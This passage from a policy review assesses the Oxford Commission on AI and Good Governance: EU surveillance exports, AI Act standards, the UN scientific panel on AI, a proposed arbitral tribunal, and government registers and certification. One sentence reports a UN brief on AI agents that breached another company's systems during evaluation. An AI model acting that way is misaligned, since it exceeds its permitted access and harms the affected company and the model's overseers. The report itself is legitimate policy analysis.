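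The study covers three types of product, the first of which is facial recognition and analysis. IDEMIA's systems identify people, whereas FaceReader, made by the Dutch company Noldus, is meant to detect their emotions. It finds a face in an image, maps the position of its features and classifies the expression as an emotion such as happy or angry. Noldus says FaceReader is for behavioural research, not surveillance. Au cited researchers who dispute that a face reliably reveals emotion, and a study in which such systems rated Black people's faces as angrier than white people's.

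The second type is speech recognition. The French company Nexa Technologies, formerly Amesys, sold a system called Eagle that intercepted communications by inspecting the contents of data as they crossed a network. Much of this needed no AI, because staff could write fixed rules to filter the data. AI was then used to transcribe and translate calls and to identify suspects' voices. This matters because no police force has enough staff to listen to a whole country's phone calls.

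The third type, behavioural analysis and nudging, is much less clear. It includes Cambridge Analytica, which misused up to 87 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. But it also includes the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as part of the British government and has tested messages encouraging people on bail to turn up in court. Such testing isn't mass surveillance in any ordinary sense and needn't involve AI. Au conceded that almost any data analysis or market research could fit this category.

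The study relies on press reports, leaked documents, company brochures and the work of campaign groups, which often draw on one another. Au warned that the data were neither exhaustive nor necessarily representative, and that they leaned towards sources in English. The products were chosen because they were controversial, so the study can't show how common abuse is. It also doesn't establish the size of the European trade. The figure of $3.86 billion for facial recognition in 2020, for example, covers the whole world and includes private customers. The study does provide a detailed account of how particular companies and products work.

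Au alleged a gap in EU law. The draft AI Act of 2021 would have banned real-time remote biometric identification (software that picks people out of a crowd as they pass) in public places, with wide exceptions for the police. But companies could still have developed banned systems in Europe and sold them elsewhere, making people in other countries their test subjects. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which controls exports with both civilian and military uses, did not close the gap because it omitted many digital surveillance tools. Au therefore called for bans or pauses on sales of the most harmful technologies, checks on the effects of EU rules abroad, proportionate penalties, and oversight that doesn't depend on journalists and campaigners to discover abuses.

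The study came out two months after the new version of the Dual-Use Regulation began to apply on 9 September 2021, but does not discuss it. The new version requires an exporter to get a licence even for an unlisted surveillance tool if the exporter's government has warned that the buyer may use it for repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns of such a purpose on its own must tell the authorities. But the rule covers only tools specially designed for covert surveillance, so it may not cover an ordinary facial recognition system.

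The AI Act's first prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The gap is narrower than in 2021, but the rules apply to systems sold or used in the EU, so they still don't stop a company from selling a banned system to a government elsewhere.

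### Standards under the EU AI Act

The AI Act bans few systems. It places most of its demands on "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who is eligible for benefits, select students or assess immigrants. The rules for these systems depend heavily on technical standards, which are the subject of the commission's last working paper, *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* (McFadden, Jones and colleagues, 2021). The paper studied the draft Act, public documents from standards bodies and responses to EU consultations.

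The draft required providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use good data, keep logs and arrange human oversight. Harmonised standards supply details that providers would otherwise have to work out themselves, such as how much testing for bias is enough. The European Commission requests a standard from one or more of three recognised organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, after a committee of member states has voted on the request. Experts at the organisation then draft the standard by consensus. The European Commission checks the result and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

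From then on, the law presumes that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider may ignore the standard but must then show compliance another way, which usually costs more. In some cases, a provider that follows the standard may also assess its own system instead of using an outside assessor.

Writing such a standard can involve a policy choice. For example, a standard for software that flags benefit claims as possibly fraudulent might require the software to flag innocent people from different ethnic groups at the same rate, or it might only require the provider to measure and record the difference. Either standard would give the provider the same legal protection, but the first would protect claimants more.

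McFadden and colleagues asked whether standards bodies were equipped to protect fundamental rights, and they gave good reasons for doubt. Most of the people who write standards are engineers from companies with a stake in the outcome, and in practice they tend to favour their employers' interests. Human rights experts often feel unwelcome. No human rights organisation was among the 138 respondents when the European Commission consulted on its plans for standards in general. The paper did not conclude that the draft handed policy to standards bodies. The closest it came was quoting a respondent to an EU consultation who warned against using standards "to shift regulatory power to private actors".

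The EU also had little experience to draw on. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) pointed out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that it had used harmonised standards for product safety but never to certify compliance with fundamental rights. A test for whether a toy is safe is easier to write than one for whether a system treats people fairly, partly because a developer can't foresee every use of the software.

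The draft contained two safeguards. National authorities could order changes to a system that complied with the Act but still endangered people's rights, and the European Commission could write its own "common specifications" where standards were missing or inadequate. McFadden and colleagues were wary of common specifications too, because they would give the European Commission wide discretion and bypass the expertise of the standards bodies.

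Their seven recommendations included more resources for standards bodies, training for newcomers, and early publication of plans so that public interest groups could take part. They also suggested a fast-track process, but this is hard to reconcile with wider participation, and they warned that haste would probably lower the quality of the standards.

The concern about time was justified. The European Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025. That October they agreed on emergency measures, which the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes. A draft that did well in a public enquiry could be published without a formal vote, and small groups of experts who were already active would finish the drafting. This probably saves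 time, but it also makes it harder for newcomers to have any influence.

The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to run its work on AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026, whereas European Parliament Research gives October. Neither source makes clear whether the standard's reference had appeared in the Official Journal, which is required for a presumption of conformity. The other standards were still unfinished in October.

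Partly because of these delays, the EU used the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the Act, to postpone the high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses, such as benefits and education, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. Until then, a public body that wants these protections has to write them into its contracts. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complained that the EU had only delayed the rules and had left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

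Industry still dominates the drafting of standards. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged this in a letter that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published, but called it "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. Consumers have had some influence. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

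Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* reports its objections that the standards bodies need not disclose who works on the standards, that they do not publish minutes, and that the European Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more transparent.

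## The final recommendations and what became of them

The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance made three recommendations in its final report, *AI in the Public Service*. The first was to create two international bodies, one for research and one for settling disputes. The second was for national governments to train their staff and give them practical guides. The third combined public information campaigns, disclosure of the AI that governments use, and a certification system. The commissioners expected the research body to support much of the work on the other recommendations, since it would supply evidence for the guides, might design the certification system, and could run an international database of AI in government.

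Five years later, the UN has a scientific panel on AI, and Britain and some other countries have guides and public registers, but hardly any of this appears to come from the commission. There seems to be no tribunal and no global certificate for public service AI.

### A scientific body

The commissioners wanted the research body to resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. It would organise peer review and establish where researchers agreed about the design, procurement, implementation and effects of public service AI. The commissioners thought the body would matter most to governments without their own community of engineers and social researchers. For example, a health ministry considering a system to prioritise patients could find out how similar systems had performed elsewhere instead of relying on the supplier's account.

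They hoped to start work on international collaboration at the UN's Summit of the Future, which they expected in September 2023. The summit took place a year later, and governments there adopted the Global Digital Compact, which included a commitment to create a scientific panel on AI. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 and in February 2026 appointed its members from more than 2,600 applicants. The members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

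The panel differs from the commission's proposal in several ways.

| | Commission's proposal (2021) | UN panel (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI in public services | All non-military AI |
| Members | Computer, social and policy researchers; no number given | 40 experts, at most two of any nationality |
| National policies | Evaluates the choices of member states | Does not prescribe policy |
| Standards | Supplies evidence for standards, certification and toolkits | Sets no rules and enforces no standards |
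| Main output | Scientific consensus on how public service AI is working | Annual report, with briefs on particular issues |

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. The seven domains that the UN (2026) listed for the preliminary report include economics, security and human rights, but not public administration. In September the panel issued its first thematic brief, which the UN announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief covers AI agents that breached another company's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them. It is important work, but an official choosing software for a benefits office will probably find little help in it.

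The commission's version would also have been harder to run, because a body that evaluated its members' policies would sometimes have to criticise the governments it depended on. The commissioners did not explain how it would remain independent of those governments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that governments need scientific advice that takes account of politics, but scientists need freedom from political pressure to give credible advice. The UN panel avoids some of this tension because it does not tell governments what to do and the UN does not review its findings.

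The UN panel's more immediate origin is *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The advisory body, a temporary group of experts, recommended a panel of 30 to 50 members that would report every year. It treated the IPCC as a precedent but thought no existing scientific body suited AI well enough to be copied directly.

Wendy Hall, one of the Oxford commissioners, sat on the advisory body and, according to Responsible AI UK, was its only British expert. She is the clearest personal link between the commission and the UN panel. But the advisory body did not mention the commission when it proposed the panel, and the idea was older than either group. In December 2018, Canada and France had announced plans for an international panel on AI similar to the IPCC. Those plans became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence,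 which the commissioners praised in their final report but considered too exclusive. Hall was also only one of the advisory body's 38 members, and she could have come across the idea in many places.

Philip Howard helped found a separate scientific body, the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), which studies threats such as the manipulation of online information. It launched publicly in May 2023 with Howard as chair. Commissioner Safiya Noble was due to take part in one of the launch discussions.

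The International Panel on the Information Environment does not seem to have grown out of the commission. The Oxford Martin School's *International Panel on the Information Environment launches at 2023 Nobel Prize Summit* (2023) traces the idea to the Nobel Prize Summit of 2021. *With Climate Panel as a Beacon, Global Group Takes On Misinformation* (Myers, 2023) credits Sheldon Himelfarb, the other co-founder, with outlining it there. That summit took place in April, eight months before the commission's final report. If one project influenced the other, the commission may have borrowed the comparison with the IPCC from Himelfarb and Howard's plan, though neither account mentions the commission.

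The IPIE has since done some of the research the commissioners wanted. They had asked for scientific work on how to audit algorithms, and an IPIE panel spent nine months producing a global framework for AI audits. The IPIE reported that the same panel also sent comments to the UN advisory body. Howard connects the commission to the IPIE, and both worked on auditing, but the framework is advice from scientists that no government has to follow.

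### A tribunal for disputes about AI

The second body would have been an arbitral tribunal, whose decisions bind parties that have agreed in advance to accept them. The commission argued that legislation could not keep up with AI and that most national arbitration courts lacked the technical knowledge to judge disputes about it. The tribunal would have had a diverse panel of judges, a secretariat, and a seat in a politically neutral country. Government and industry would have paid for it, with safeguards to stop them influencing its decisions. People outside a dispute could have submitted information, as they can in some national courts.

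Suppose a welfare ministry buys fraud-detection software from a foreign company. The software wrongly flags thousands of claimants, the ministry refuses to pay, and the company blames the ministry's data. If both had opted in to the tribunal, it could examine the system and decide who owed what. If the loser then refused to pay, the winner could ask a national court to enforce the decision under the New York Convention of 1958, which requires courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards, with some exceptions. The commissioners counted 168 countries that had joined the convention.

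One obstacle is sovereign immunity, which generally protects a state from the courts of other countries. The commissioners wrote that governments would have to waive it. Many probably would for a contract like the one above. Governments already accept arbitration in commercial contracts and investment treaties, and under British and American law a state that has agreed to arbitrate generally can't claim immunity from court proceedings about the arbitration.

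A party that wins a case against a state may still struggle to collect the money. In Britain, the State Immunity Act 1978 treats immunity from enforcement separately from immunity from suit. The winner usually needs the state's written consent to seize its property, or has to find property that the state uses for commercial purposes. The commissioners did not distinguish between these two kinds of immunity. Some countries' own laws also limit arbitration by public bodies. French law generally bars it, with exceptions that include some international contracts.

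The claimants in this example are in a weaker position. The commissioners wanted the tribunal to resolve disputes involving the "subjects" of AI systems, but they described an opt-in only for public and private sector actors. Someone the software wrongly flagged for fraud has no contract with the supplier and no agreement to arbitrate with the ministry. A government could offer arbitration to everyone a system affects, as governments do for foreign investors in some treaties, but it seems unlikely to do so for benefits, policing or asylum, because this would move public decisions out of its own courts.

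Even if it did, the New York Convention might not help. A court can refuse to enforce an award if its national law does not allow arbitrators to decide the subject, or if the award conflicts with public policy. Countries may also restrict the convention to commercial disputes, and many have. The commissioners added that governments would be bound only "within the boundaries of national laws", which gives a reluctant government another way to avoid being bound. They also wanted private parties to give up appeals elsewhere. That may suit two companies, but it could deprive someone who has lost a benefit of their most useful protection.

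The commissioners' main model was the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which they admired for its speed and expertise. Athletes use it largely because sports federations require them to accept it before they can compete. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely chosen arbitration, and that she should have had a public hearing. An AI tribunal would have no similar power over governments, though a government could require its suppliers to accept the tribunal as a condition of bidding.

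The commissioners also expected its decisions to create useful precedents. Arbitrators' decisions are often confidential and usually don't bind later tribunals, so this tribunal would have needed unusual rules on publication and consistency. The commissioners left such details for negotiation.

No tribunal dedicated to public service AI seems to have appeared by 2026. JAMS, an American arbitration company, introduced rules for AI disputes in 2024, but they apply only where the parties agree to them and give governments no special role. The UN's advisory body did not propose a tribunal either. It considered an international AI agency that might investigate incidents and verify that states met their obligations, but did not recommend creating one yet.

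### Training and toolkits

The second recommendation was more ordinary and much easier to carry out. The commissioners knew that training takes time and money, so they proposed toolkits with good practices and "simple decision matrices" for officials to use in the meantime. They also wanted each government to keep a central store of knowledge so that departments could learn from each other. Public agencies would lead on design, procurement and implementation, while outside organisations would do much of the checking. The report does not include a sample toolkit, a target for staff numbers or an estimate of cost.

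The British government had already published a guide to using AI in the public sector in 2019 and *Guidelines for AI Procurement* in June 2020, a month before the commission's launch. The guidelines advised buyers to assess their data before going to market, assemble a team with varied skills, and avoid both "black box" algorithms and vendor lock-in. This advice covers much of what the commission later recommended.

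In February 2025 the Government Digital Service followed these with the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, a longer guide organised around ten principles. It advised officials to learn the limits of AI, keep meaningful human control, involve procurement staff from the start and plan for a system's whole life. It also told them to use the right tool for the job, a point the commission had raised in 2020. The overlap is considerable, but such advice was common by then, so it isn't evidence that the playbook drew on the commission's work.

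Departments have lacked the staff to use these guides. A month after the playbook came out, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that about half of the digital and data roles the civil service advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled. In an earlier National Audit Office survey, 70% of responding government bodies described a lack of skills as a barrier to using AI. Old technology was another obstacle, with an estimated 28% of central government systems out of date in 2024.

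The committee also found no system for collecting lessons from pilot projects, which would have been close to the store of knowledge the commissioners had wanted. The staffing figures cover digital work in general, so they don't measure how many people can evaluate an AI system. Still, a department that can't fill ordinary technical posts will probably struggle to hire someone who can question a supplier about its training data.

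The early guidance did not settle the problem of lock-in either. *AI and the Public Sector* (2026), from the British campaign group Open Rights Group, proposes changing procurement practice so that public bodies avoid lock-in, six years after the government advised buyers to do so. Britain is also a fairly easy test of whether a government can produce such guidance. The commissioners were particularly concerned about governments with little capacity to regulate or adopt technology, which have fewer specialists to write it.

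### Campaigns, disclosure and certification

In the first part of its third recommendation, the commission wanted governments to spend substantial sums on persuasive campaigns about "benevolent uses" of AI in familiar areas such as traffic management and early diagnosis. The campaigns would also address justified concerns, and the commissioners accepted that public trust is desirable only if the systems deserve it.

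This is the weakest of the proposals. The World Risk Poll question that the commission's researchers analysed did not mention government, and the final report cites no evidence that campaigns increase trust. People also can't learn from an advertisement about traffic lights whether a system for assessing benefits works. General education seems more useful. In Finland, for example, the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor launched a free online course, *Elements of AI*, in 2018, before the commission existed. It teaches people what AI is without promoting their government's use of it.

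The commissioners were more specific about disclosure, suggesting notices on government websites, central databases, and public lists of suppliers and of systems that governments had built themselves. Amsterdam and Helsinki had opened public registers of their algorithms in September 2020. Britain launched what became the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard on 29 November 2021, two weeks before the commission's final report. The standard gives public bodies a common form for recording what a tool does, why they use it, what data it needs and how people oversee it.

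The British standard therefore can't be a result of the final report. It originated in a November 2020 recommendation by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, to require public bodies to disclose algorithms that significantly influence important decisions about individuals.

The standard was voluntary at first. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. This requirement was set by policy, not by an Act of Parliament, and had exemptions for areas such as national security. Councils, whose projects Vogl wanted on a public platform, may publish records but don't have to. According to the Public Accounts Committee, the register held only 33 records in January 2025, more than three years after the launch. Even a complete record is a department's description of its own system, and readers can't use it to test whether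 the system is accurate or fair.

Certification could fill some of that gap. The commissioners wanted a global system that tested public service AI for safety and quality, repeated its checks over time, and kept a public record of government uses that fell short. They did not think this would discourage innovation, citing existing checks on financial trading software and gambling machines. But a gambling machine has fixed rules and a known pay-out rate, while a system that predicts which families need help can work well in one city and badly in another because the records or the population differ. A certificate would have to cover the system and where and why an agency used it, and the agency would need a new assessment when any of these changed.

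Nothing on that scale seems to exist. Since December 2023 organisations have been able to seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors check a company's procedures but do not vouch for every product it sells. The EU's harmonised standards are unfinished. In August 2026 the Open Rights Group in Britain was still proposing periodic audits of algorithms and mandatory reporting of incidents.

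### Evidence of the commission's influence

The commissioners ended their report with three actions for governments and others to take immediately. The first was a feasibility study to work out what the two international bodies would cost, where they should be based and who might lead them. The second was to consult existing organisations, such as UNESCO and the UN Development Programme, and the third was to hold discussions at major international events. The report was the commission's last publication, so someone else would have had to arrange the feasibility study, and nobody seems to have done so. The Summit of the Future did produce an agreement on a scientific panel, but there is no available record of the commission taking part in the negotiations.

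The final report does not name the agencies to which the commission submitted evidence, and the commission's website has no section for submissions. Web searches for the commission's name in evidence to the UK Parliament, European Commission consultations and submissions to the UN's human rights office found nothing. A general search for citations also found nothing. These searches could easily have missed a document, and they did not cover OECD or UNESCO publications or academic databases. The lack of results is a reason to doubt that the commission had much direct influence, but it does not rule it out. Scholars may well have cited the working papers, which contain most of the research.

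Larger organisations have since taken up the same subject. In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells described a UN report of May 2025 on how states and businesses should buy and use AI. The news site Regfollower reported that the OECD published a study of AI in 11 areas of government in September 2025. Both are close to the commission's interests, but that alone is weak evidence of its influence, because procurement and bias had become obvious topics for anyone studying AI in government.

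Work by other people at Oxford can also easily be mistaken for the commission's. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a separate group at the university, made detailed proposals for the UN panel while governments were negotiating its design, including a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of experts. This documented Oxford contribution to the debate came more than three years after the commission had finished.

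Several commissioners had influence of their own, which makes it harder to isolate the commission's. Hall gave evidence on AI governance to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in February 2023, and the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists her as a professor at Southampton. Rumman Chowdhury lost her job at Twitter in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, and later co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Tom Fletcher became the UN's humanitarian chief in November 2024. This is a senior post in the organisation that now hosts the scientific panel, but his job is to coordinate emergency aid.
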